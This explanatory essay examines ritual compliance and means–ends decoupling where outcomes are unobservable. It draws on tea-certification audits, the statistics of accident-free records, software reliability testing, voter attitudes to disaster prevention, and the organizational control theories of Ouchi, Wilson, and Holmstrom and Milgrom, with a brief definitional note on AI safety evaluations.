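# Ritual compliance where outcomes cannot be observed

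## What is ritual compliance, and when is an outcome unobservable?

Ritual compliance means carrying out required procedures with little or no effect on the outcome they are meant to secure. Organization theorists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly under the name "decoupling", and expect it most where outsiders have trouble seeing results. This is true of many safeguards. For example, a regulator can easily confirm that an engineer inspected a reactor on a given date, but it is much harder to confirm that the inspection made an accident less likely.

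Ethical labels on tea are a modest example. Certification schemes such as Fairtrade and Rainforest Alliance set rules on how plantations treat their workers, arrange audits, and allow the tea to carry a logo. A shopper who pays extra for the logo cannot tell from the tea whether the people who picked it had access to a toilet. In *The Global Business of Forced Labour*, LeBaron (2018) compared plantations with and without such labels in Assam and Kerala, two tea-growing regions of India. Her team surveyed 536 workers on 22 plantations, according to her summary on the blog of SPERI, the University of Sheffield institute that published the report.

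| What tea workers reported | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| No round-the-clock electricity | 40% | 23% |
| No access to a toilet | 30% | 20% |
| Management withheld benefits | 17% | 12% |
| Unfair deductions from wages | 36% | 45% |
| Had gone into debt | 54% | 53% |
| Daily wage, Assam | 146 rupees | 145 rupees |
| Daily wage, Kerala | 312 rupees | 312 rupees |

The figures cannot show what certification changed, because they pool four schemes and plantations choose whether to seek a label. A badly run plantation, for example, may have joined and improved. But the figures do show that shoppers who wanted to know how the workers lived would have learned almost nothing from the logo.

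An outcome is what a rule-maker wants to bring about, in this case workers who are healthy and fairly paid. A procedure is a step that someone can prescribe and record, such as a yearly audit or wearing a mask. A proxy is something measurable used in place of an outcome that can't be measured. The shopper uses the logo as a proxy for decent treatment, and the auditor uses the number of masks in the field on the day of the visit as a proxy for safe work all year.

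### Opacity

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, uses "opacity" to mean how hard it is for observers to see what organizations do, what their actions cause and what results follow.

Causal complexity means that many factors affect one another, sometimes in loops, so nobody can trace a result back to one rule. For example, several labels ban child labor outright, but small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school. An auditor can therefore confirm that no child works on a farm without knowing whether the farm's children are better off.

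Practice multiplicity means that organizations in the same field do things in many ways, often for good local reasons. Irrigation that makes sense in the subtropics may not make sense on poor, dry soil. An inspector who finds two farms watering their crops differently has no common standard for judging which manages its water well.

Behavioral invisibility, the simplest of the three, means that outsiders cannot watch what a company does. Plantations are remote, and no one can tell from the leaf how a company treats its pesticide sprayers. A company that doesn't want to pay for protective clothing can therefore pretend to provide it.

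Wijen's argument is conceptual, and his cases illustrate it without testing it. They do show that opacity comes in degrees. He describes athletics as a fairly transparent field, where a limited set of rules is enough and strict drug testing does not interfere with fair play.

How observable an outcome is also depends on who is looking and how much time and money they have. LeBaron's project took two years and an international team to learn what the shopper could not see and what an auditor, visiting once a year, did not see. Much of what people call unobservable is merely too slow or too expensive for the person judging to find out. Some of it, though, can't be observed with any amount of time or money. Everyone can see that a reactor ran for a year without an accident, but nobody can observe how much the inspections contributed to that, because nobody can see what would have happened without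 them.

### Two kinds of decoupling

An organization can adopt a policy on paper without carrying it out (policy–practice decoupling), or carry it out without achieving the policy's goal (means–ends decoupling). Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means–ends decoupling is the more prevalent and consequential of the two, but that scholars long overlooked it and studied policy–practice decoupling instead.

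The tea plantations had a gap between policy and practice. Workers told LeBaron that management enforced the rules on safety equipment while the certifier was visiting and dropped them the next day. One said sprayers were supposed to change clothes in the muster room before and after work, but the company kept to this only when the certifier came.

In Kerala, by contrast, employers generally kept the wage rule. The schemes required at least the legal minimum wage, 250 rupees a day for unskilled farm workers and 290 for semi-skilled ones, and most workers earned more. The average was 312 rupees on certified and uncertified plantations alike, roughly half of the $9.25 a day that LeBaron gives as a living wage in India. A plantation could meet the label's wage standard in full without its workers earning more than those on uncertified plantations or enough to live on. This reading goes a little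 beyond LeBaron's, which emphasizes broken rules, and Kerala workers also complained of unfair deductions.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) draw the same distinction in *Decoupling revisited*. They interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organizations around San Francisco about strategic planning, which funders often demand. Ninety-three of the organizations had a plan or were writing their first. Some of these never put the plan into practice, which the paper calls "symbolic adoption". Others made planning a routine that had little to do with their main work, which it calls "symbolic implementation".

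Bromley and colleagues measure a practice against the organization's own core goals, so a company's recycling program can count as decoupled even if it recycles a great deal. Wijen instead measures a practice against the goals of whoever wrote the rule. Wijen's version is the useful one for safeguards, because the people a safeguard protects are mostly outside the organization that runs it.

Closer monitoring may replace a gap between policy and practice with one between policy and goal. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of research since 2000, describes how organizations put into effect policies they had adopted for show as outsiders check more, which leaves the gap between the policy and its goal. Wijen goes further and suspects that remedies for one gap can widen the other. Jabbouri and colleagues also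 think the gap between policy and practice has become less likely in modern organizations, but the sprayers' changing room suggests that it persists where checks happen once a year.

### What ritual compliance is not

Fraud requires someone to knowingly give a false picture in order to gain by it, but ritual compliance can happen without anyone lying. LeBaron calls the staging of safety gear cheating, which is the right word if the managers meant to mislead the certifier. The audit was also a ritual, because the certifier's auditor arrived on schedule, checked the items on the list and recorded them honestly, while the sprayers worked without protection on all the other days. In Kerala, ritual compliance with the wage rule didn't require anyone to cheat.

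A sound method lowers the odds of harm but still fails sometimes. Whether a procedure is a ritual depends on its effect over many cases, so a single disaster or a quiet year can't settle the question. The literature is not always careful about this. Jabbouri and colleagues treat a research consortium as a case of means–ends decoupling. The consortium put substantial resources into a joint project and missed its goal, but that may simply be a normal result in research.

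Goodhart's law is more closely related to ritual compliance. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in the 1970s in a discussion of monetary policy, and in its popular form it states that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. A surprise visit to a plantation where nobody cared about the result would give a fair sample of ordinary safety practice. If the label depends on the visit and the date is announced, the sample is no longer ordinary. Goodhart's law describes how a proxy that once worked stops working when people have a reason to influence it. A ritual may have started as a useful proxy, but it may also be a procedure that never had much to do with the outcome and that people continue out of habit or because a contract requires it.

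The word "ritual" has two senses. In everyday criticism it means an empty procedure, and this is the sense used in "ritual compliance". Anthropologists and sociologists more often mean a ceremony through which a group keeps up its shared values, such as an oath or a funeral. A ritual of this second kind can have real effects, and some writers treat it as a form of control. Wijen recommends something similar as a way to make people care about the purpose of a rule as well as its letter. He urges standard-setters to train members regularly in a standard's goals, and points to farmers' clubs, where growers learn from each other and form bonds. A morning safety briefing could be a ritual in either sense, and which one could vary from day to day.

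### The terms in artificial intelligence

People working on AI safety, a younger field, face the same difficulty. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it deceives its users. In the terms above, the absence of a catastrophe is the outcome, running the evaluation is a procedure, and the model's score is a proxy.

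### The claim in four links

People who complain about ritual compliance usually reason that when nobody can see an organization's results, those who judge it look at its procedures, so the organization moves its effort there and the goal suffers. This decline isn't inevitable, because the process can stop at any step.

Hidden outcomes may later become observable. Wijen notes that satellites and webcams now make it possible to monitor producers closely at modest cost. According to *Bleeding bananas* (2026), a press release from the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, Rainforest Alliance suspended a Guatemalan banana plantation's certificate in response to the group's investigation of abuses there. But the case also suggests that certification can leave abuses hidden, since the plantation held its certificate until campaigners investigated.

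Evaluators who cannot see the final result still have some choice about what to require and how to check it. Some standards, such as the international environmental management standard ISO 14000, cover a company's processes, while others, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's for timber, set absolute performance requirements. Auditors can also visit unannounced, as the Fair Labor Association's do at some large clothing and footwear factories. With performance requirements and unannounced visits, auditors still cannot directly observe whether workers or forests are better off, but they get much closer than they would by reading a file.

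Ritual compliance may also leave effort unchanged. Bromley and Powell contend that attempts to monitor opaque activities often divert resources from core goals, but LeBaron's findings from the Ghanaian cocoa trade suggest that certification changed too little on farms to have diverted much effort. One producer said that he applied the same labor standards to the cocoa he sold as certified and to the rest, and 95 percent of the workers did not know whether their farm was certified.

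The last link, from displaced effort to a damaged goal, is the hardest to establish, partly because procedures sometimes work. In *Effects of Fairtrade on the livelihoods of poor rural workers*, Meemken, Sellare, Kouame and colleagues (2019) surveyed cocoa workers and their employers in Côte d'Ivoire. Fairtrade raised wages and reduced poverty among people employed by the cooperatives, where it checks labor standards regularly, but did neither for farm workers, whose workplaces are costly to inspect and rarely checked. Regular checking may explain the difference. It may also be that certified cooperatives expanded their services and so created more and better-paid jobs, which would have helped their staff even without inspections.

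The wider record is similarly mixed. *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) drew on 43 quantitative studies and found limited evidence overall, with better prices for producers but no apparent gain in workers' wages.

A procedure that does nothing also does not necessarily do harm, which is the last step in the chain. It can do harm by wasting effort or by giving false reassurance. Re:Structure Lab's *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (2022) argues that audits and labels create an "illusion of progress" and so crowd out remedies that would work. LeBaron's interviews lend this some support. Certifiers told her that they could not guarantee their standards, while large companies increasingly cited certified purchasing as a key part of their strategy against forced labor. To show that workers were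 worse off as a result, one would also have to know what those companies would have done without the labels, and they might have done nothing.

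## What can a record without accidents tell us?

Every preventive measure raises the same difficulty as the tea labels, because a harm has been prevented only if it would otherwise have happened. Suppose an inspector's visit prompts a technician to replace a valve that would have failed three years later. The valve doesn't fail, and nobody learns that the visit mattered. At the plant next door, the inspector signs the form without looking at the valves, which happen to be sound. Both plants report another year without an accident.

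When a harm is common, researchers can use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without a safeguard, which they call the counterfactual. A vaccine trial works because enough unvaccinated people fall ill for the difference to show. If a harm occurs once in thousands of years, both groups will probably have no cases, however well the safeguard works.

### The rule of three

A clean record can still put an upper bound on the accident rate. Suppose a plant has the same chance p of an accident every year, and that one year has no influence on the next. Its chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run this long would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians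 call this the rule of three. Zero events in n unit-years give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the yearly rate.

An engineer who wants to support an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore needs about 30,000 accident-free unit-years. A fleet of 400 plants, roughly the number of power reactors in the world, would take 75 years to accumulate them. Pooling their records makes sense only if the plants are alike. Ten accident-free years at a single plant cannot rule out an average of one accident every four years.

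Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the same rule to published series of keyhole operations on the gallbladder and appendix. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

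The bound is the highest accident rate that fits the data reasonably well, so it is a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when later decisions depend on them. For example, a regulator who ranked plants by their upper bounds would send inspectors to the newest plants rather than to old ones with long records and worn equipment. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with everything else one knows.

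### Two plants, one clean record

Suppose a regulator takes charge of one of two plants without knowing which. One has a yearly accident risk of 1% and the other 0.1%, and she thinks hers is equally likely to be either. Ten years pass without an accident. The safer plant had a 99.0% chance of an accident-free decade (0.999^10), and the riskier one had a 90.4% chance (0.99^10). Her probability that she has the safer plant should now be 0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904), or about 52%.

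She would need about 325 years without an accident to be 95% sure she had the safer plant. An accident in the first year would have made her 91% sure she had the riskier one, because accidents are ten times as likely there. If she had watched both plants and neither had an accident, she would have learned nothing about which was safer, because two clean records are equally likely whichever one it is.

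A manager who lets safeguards decay until the yearly risk of an accident rises from 0.1% to 1% still has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and many managers don't stay in one job that long.

### Why testing does not close the gap

Engineers can test a safety system instead of waiting for accidents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for aircraft control software required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

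They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test lasts 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than using them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. If she starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for t hours without failing, her probability that it will run for another s hours is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, she therefore gives the system an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe the system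 is that reliable before the test begins.

A common source of that belief is the developer's method, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a method's past success gives little support either. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance of failure on the eleventh is one in twelve. Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that all the projects were alike and that someone had established that the first ten met their targets.

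In experiments, running two programs written by separate teams side by side reduced failures, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Independent programs would very rarely fail at the same time, but these did so more often, partly because an input that makes one program fail tends to be hard for the other too.

Faster computers have since shifted some of these limits. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but point out that confidence then depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

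Certifiers still have to decide whether an aircraft may fly. Littlewood and Strigini describe DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting a different, insufficient method because nobody could prove that probability. They admit that some people called this a caricature. Others used the same mathematics to argue that certifying without a demonstration was correct, since nobody can demonstrate one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that after twenty years there was little hard evidence on whether the standard's practices make software safer.

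### How voters treat prevention

Elections offer a way to measure whether people reward work whose benefits they can't see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared spending in the three years before each election with the vote for the president's party, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

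Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by $7.37 within one election cycle and by about $15 in total. These estimates are rough. The standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

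Voters may fail to reward spending on disaster preparedness because they can't see the damage it prevented. Healy and Malhotra consider this explanation among several, and their data can't separate it from the others. Voters rewarded relief spending only when individuals received the money directly, so they may just prefer direct payments. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to test whether voters would reward prevention if they were paid for it directly.

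In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked 810 villagers in a flood-prone region of southern Malawi to choose six times between two invented candidates for parliament. The candidates differed at random in how hard they had worked on a preparedness plan and on relief, and in whether the plan had limited the flood damage. Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But this preference largely disappeared when villagers were told that the plan had limited the damage, which people don't see in a real flood. Such a plan earned a candidate about as much support as donating funds to the village.

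American surveys also suggest that voters care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. People can approve of prevention in a survey without giving anything up, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. They suggest that voters may hear too little about prevention spending to reward it. This fits Healy and Malhotra's own counterexample, airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, where the government spent heavily on precautions that were easy to see.

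### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent very large sums on repairs before January 1, 2000, and the day passed with few serious failures. Critics concluded that much of the money had been wasted, and pointed to countries such as Italy that had prepared less and seemed to fare about as well. Defenders replied that the repairs had prevented failures, and that the less prepared countries depended less on old systems or used software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone.

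Programmers could test part of this counterfactual by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching an unrepaired program fail, so there is little doubt that the fault was real. Nobody could run the same test on a whole economy to see how many failures people would have caught and worked around within a day. The critics' best evidence is the comparison between countries, but because the repairs spread across borders with the software, it bears mainly on whether the most cautious countries overspent. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

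### Near misses and precursors

The main reply to all this is that accidents rarely happen without precursors, which are observable events, such as near misses, that could have led to the accident. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz argue that organizations with few accidents to study can learn from accidents that almost happened, such as near collisions between aircraft. They also note that a near collision is ambiguous, since it shows both that planes can come dangerously close and that pilots can avoid each other.

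People often find a record without accidents reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. They argue that organizations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes, and their participants judged the two similarly. In a second experiment, participants read data on failures, and only some also read a final paragraph about near misses (screenshots in the electronic companion, 2008). Those who read it went on to make riskier choices.

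Counting precursors also saves less observation time than it seems to. Suppose an accident happens only when a plant's main cooling pump stops, which it does once in ten years, and the backup pump then fails to start. To keep accidents below 1 in 10,000 a year, the backup must fail no more than once in 1,000 stops. By the rule of three, showing this from the stops alone takes 3,000 stops without a backup failure. At one stop per ten plant-years, that is 30,000 plant-years, the same number needed to show the accident rate directly from accident-free years.

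We can learn more from a record without accidents if we know something about the path to an accident. If operators start the backup pump every week as a test, 400 plants with similar pumps will make 3,000 starts in about two months. This saves a great deal of time, but it assumes that the backup works as well in an emergency as in a routine test. An earthquake that stops the main pump could also wreck the backup.

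Tracking precursors won't reveal accidents whose early steps nobody has thought to look for. This problem is especially serious for software because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than a measurable build-up of strain. Small events can also be a poor guide to large ones. A bank can check its risk model against its losses every trading day and still learn little about a crisis.

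Aviation and nuclear regulators collect reports of precursors to accidents, but the number of reports depends on people noticing events and being willing to report them. If a plant's reports fall by half, the plant may have become safer, or its staff may be reporting fewer of the events that occur.

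## How do organizations control work whose results they cannot measure?

Near-miss reports depend on staff who bother to write them, and a safety manager cannot easily tell which of her staff do. She still has to decide whom to hire, what to check and whom to promote, even though a year without accidents is almost no evidence of who did the job well. A management scholar, a political scientist and two economists have each explained what organizations do in this position, and their explanations differ in ways that matter for safety.

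### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a puzzle at a company Ouchi had worked with for two years. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored these items and shipped them to customers needed about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers.

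The purchasing agents could rely on a market. An agent asked three or four manufacturers for a price, and because they competed, he didn't need to find out how efficiently each one worked. His supervisor mainly had to check that he kept costs down. No market sets a price for an afternoon of packing boxes, so the warehouse foremen watched the workers, checked each one's daily output and enforced written rules. Ouchi calls this bureaucratic control. It takes more people than relying on a market because a price already contains a comparison between sellers, while a rule requires someone to watch the work and compare it with the rule.

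The warehouse also used a less visible method, control through shared values, which Ouchi calls clan control. A foreman's work is too subtle to supervise by rules alone, but a manager who promotes only workers committed to the company's aims can check on the new foremen less. Hospitals depend heavily on clan control because nobody can say how much one nurse contributed to a patient's recovery. Nurses and doctors therefore go through long training that teaches values along with skills.

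### Ouchi's four cases

The available control methods depend on whether managers understand how the work produces its results and whether they can measure those results. Ouchi gives an example for each combination.

| | Managers understand how the work produces results | Managers do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| They can measure results | Apollo moon program: check the steps or the result | Women's fashion boutique: check the result |
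| They cannot measure results | Tin-can plant: check the steps | Research laboratory: ritual and ceremony |

In the tin-can plant, engineers understand the process perfectly. If the machines and workers all follow the right steps, good cans must be coming out, so a manager doesn't need to look. The example fits its category poorly, because anyone can count cans, but it shows that checking procedures is entirely reasonable when people know for certain that the procedure produces the result.

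Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and leftover stock, and judge the buyers on those figures.

The Apollo managers could have controlled the work by its steps or by its result, since they could specify every step of the flight and would know at once whether the capsule had come back. Because a single failure would be too serious, they had hundreds of ground controllers monitor the steps. Of the four cases, this one looks most like a nuclear plant, where a failure would also be obvious but people want to prevent it rather than learn from it. Ouchi's assumption that engineers could specify everything was optimistic even for Apollo, since an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon in 1970.

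A research laboratory cannot control its scientists through rules of behavior, because no such rules lead reliably to discoveries. Nor can it rely on measured results. An obscure finding may go unappreciated for fifty years, so a manager who rewarded some scientists over others on early results would largely be guessing. According to Ouchi, the laboratory relies on ritual and ceremony instead. It hires a few people whose long schooling has taught them to care about the right things, then keeps up the ceremonies of their profession, such as conferences, journal publication and rough questioning of newcomers in seminars.

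Ouchi argues that such customs, which many people regard as quaint or useless, do what nothing else can where results cannot be measured. They reward people who show the attitudes likely to lead to success, and they remind everyone of the goal "even if they can't tell whether or not they are achieving it". They are rituals in the anthropologists' sense. For example, a plant might open every shift meeting with an account of a recent near miss. The custom produces nothing a manager could measure, but it may make a junior technician more willing to speak up.

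Clan control only works if members agree on a broad range of values and on what counts as proper behavior. They also have to stay long enough to absorb them, because people acquire values more slowly than skills. One of Ouchi's examples is the lending societies of Chinese and Japanese immigrants in the United States, which made loans that no bank would have risked and did not specify the interest rate. They could do this because only people born into the community could join, so every borrower belonged to a family network that upheld the same values. Ouchi thought that staff turnover and diversity made clans nearly unworkable as the main form of control in modern organizations. A power plant that brings in hundreds of contractors for each refueling would have the same problem.

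A clan can also drift far off course before anyone corrects it, as Ouchi admits, because its members judge one another informally. A crew that has slowly come to accept a leaking valve as normal could still keep up all its safety customs.

Ouchi argues that if managers measure what they can only measure badly, they will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior" and the organization will eventually decline. For instance, a department that counts completed inspection forms favors the inspector who fills them in fastest. Ouchi adds that close monitoring offends people, who then do only what the rules require and so need still more monitoring. He supports both claims with reasoning but no data. Adler (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, holds that the effect of formal rules depends on their purpose, since managers can design them to help employees master their work or to force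 them to put in effort.

### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by a similar pair of questions, whether managers can see their staff's daily work and whether they can see its results. He calls the daily work "outputs", a word Ouchi uses for results. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the scheme to the tasks of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

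| Kind of task | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the outcome? | Example from the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Giving policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people move off benefits |
| Coping | No | No | Care and protection social work |

Wilson's main example of a procedural agency is an army in peacetime. Officers can inspect training and equipment, but only a war would show whether they work. He argues that managers of such agencies come to care more about how people do the job than whether it achieves anything. Much safety work is procedural in this sense, since a manager can watch a fire drill but may never find out whether it would save anyone.

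Agencies whose work is harder to watch also tend to rely on procedures. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (1993), Wilson observed that the police have no real measure of their overall success because murder and robbery rates rise and fall for many reasons besides policing. The substitutes that police departments find "almost always turn out to be process measures", such as response times and arrest rates, which may have nothing to do with how much crime there is.

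Wilson proposed looking at areas smaller than a city. The police could pay a resident of one neighborhood to count panhandlers and suspected drug dealers at set times, or survey residents by telephone before and after trying a new tactic. Like the weekly pump tests in the previous section, these methods give managers something to observe closer to the work. They also have the same limit, because a tidier street is only a step toward the goal and may not bring less crime. Wilson expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to use them.

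### A bonus for paperwork

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a more exact account of the trap that Ouchi warned of. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show the conditions under which the critics are right.

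Suppose a safety inspector is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary. She spends p hours on paperwork, which her manager can measure, and v hours on vigilance, walking around the plant looking for trouble, which he can't measure. Her week is worth v × (10 + p) points to the plant, so paperwork makes vigilance more useful but is worthless without it.

| How she spends 40 hours | Paperwork (p) | Vigilance (v) | Value to the plant |
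|---|---|---|---|
| All vigilance | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| The best split | 15 | 25 | 625 |
| All paperwork | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A plant worker on a flat salary works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them, so her manager can ask for 15 hours of paperwork and 25 of vigilance, and she will do it. Suppose he then offers a bonus of $1 for each hour of paperwork. Each hour she moves from vigilance to paperwork now earns her a dollar for no extra effort, so she spends all 40 hours on paperwork. The plant pays her $40 extra and gets nothing from her week's work. A smaller bonus would have done the same damage, and measuring the paperwork better would not have helped.

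Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when two tasks compete for an employee's attention, and one that is essential cannot be measured, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. The employee must be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, since otherwise a flat salary would produce no vigilance either. She must also have no preference between the tasks, which is why the collapse is so sudden. Suppose instead that she cares about her 25 hours of vigilance, so that giving up one hour bothers her as much as losing $1, a second hour as much as losing another $2, and so on. A bonus of b dollars an hour then moves b hours from vigilance to the other task, and the week is worth (25 − b) × (25 + b), or 625 − b². A $5 bonus lowers the value only to 600, a $10 bonus lowers it to 525,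 and it takes a $25 bonus to reduce it to zero. Any bonus still draws effort from vigilance, but how much depends on how much she cares, which is the quality Ouchi's laboratory selects for.

It also matters whether the two tasks really compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when the employee does some of both tasks, which in simplified notation is

bonus = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

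Here B₁ is what one more hour of paperwork is worth to the plant, B₂ is what one more hour of vigilance is worth, and k is how many hours of vigilance she drops for each extra hour of paperwork. R is zero or more, and grows with her dislike of risk and with the error in measuring her paperwork. At the best split in the example, B₁ and B₂ are both 25 and k is 1, so the bonus should be zero. If vigilance were worth more than 25, the manager should charge her for doing paperwork.

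But k can also be negative. If a form requires the inspector to read a pressure gauge, filling it in makes her look at the gauge, so more paperwork brings more vigilance. The formula then gives a larger bonus than the paperwork alone would justify. The economic case against rewarding paperwork therefore applies only to forms that take people away from the real job, and whether a form does so depends on what it requires.

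Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain that managers can get employees to give a job more attention without extra pay by removing distractions, for example by forbidding personal calls. On this view, the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a sensible response to work that managers can't measure. Managers can also split jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for pay that depends less on results.

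Holmstrom and Milgrom take their evidence from ordinary business. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically got no bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom reason that a bonus would have drawn those managers away from protecting the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The pattern fits their model, but it also fits other explanations, and none of their evidence concerns safety work.

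A reward doesn't have to be money. A regulator that renews a plant's license based on its documents is, in effect, rewarding the whole plant for paperwork.

### What each account expects of a safety department

Ouchi's framework divides the department's work by how well engineers understand it. Starting a backup pump every week is much like work in the tin-can plant, because everyone knows why the pump has to start and a manager can check that the test took place. Looking for faults that nobody has yet imagined is more like work in the research laboratory. For that task, Ouchi would choose inspectors carefully, keep them for years and accept wide differences in how they do it.

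Wilson would expect managers to supervise procedures closely in both kinds of work, because he describes what managers tend to do, whether or not it serves the goal. A department that writes a checklist for faults nobody has imagined supports Wilson's account, but it doesn't count against Ouchi's, because Ouchi would consider the checklist a mistake.

Holmstrom and Milgrom see no harm in the checklist itself as long as nobody's pay or promotion depends on it. Their advice on pay resembles a practice that Ouchi (1980) reports in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*. Japanese companies hired inexperienced workers, taught them the company's goals and then paid them by length of service and number of dependents. Ouchi and the economists differ on the effect of staff turnover, which neither tested. If a plant replaced half its experienced inspectors with equally skilled newcomers on the same salaries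 and rules, Ouchi would expect vigilance to fall, while the economists' basic model gives no reason to expect a change.

The closest thing to a large test is a study of foreign aid. *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, a Center for Global Development paper by the political scientist Dan Honig, analyzed evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine international development organizations. Autonomy was more strongly associated with success in fragile states and in kinds of projects whose outcomes were harder for outsiders to observe. This supports Ouchi's and the economists' doubts about managing such work by numbers, but it is a correlation, and organizations with more freedom may differ in other ways. The study also relied on people rating each project's success afterward, which is much easier for a road or a clinic than for an accident that was prevented.

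The finding does not mean that less control is always better. According to *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), the published version of the study, field staff whom nobody can supervise may use their freedom for their own ends, but attempts to rein them in may also harm performance. Honig's case for autonomy presumes motivated staff, and he recommends better hiring, according to *Choices, choices*, a post on the International Growth Centre's blog. This reliance on motivated staff is close to Ouchi's condition for a clan.

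### Mixed work and divided interests

Real organizations rarely fit a single category. Tavich found that paying income support to older people, which looks like a plain production task, includes preventing fraud, where officials use more discretion and managers see less. Wilson advised using his scheme "with caution". Ouchi states that no pure market, bureaucracy or clan exists. In the earlier *Organizational Control* (1975), Ouchi and Maguire studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behavior and measuring outputs are not substitutes for each other. The categories are therefore more useful for sorting tasks than for sorting whole departments.

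An organization may not be able to assign inspection and record-keeping to different people. A plant can give its training records to a clerk so that the inspector is free to inspect, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, but only the person who looked at a valve can truthfully record its condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede a similar point about factory work, where one worker can't be made responsible for the quantity of output and another for its quality.

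Trust is the more serious problem. Ouchi's 1980 paper explains that a market can cope with conflicting interests as long as everyone can see who delivered what, while a clan can cope with unclear performance as long as its members want the same thing. Clan members learn a lot about one another from small signs but couldn't prove any of it to an auditor, so a member who takes advantage of the others is hard to catch. A few such members can ruin the arrangement.

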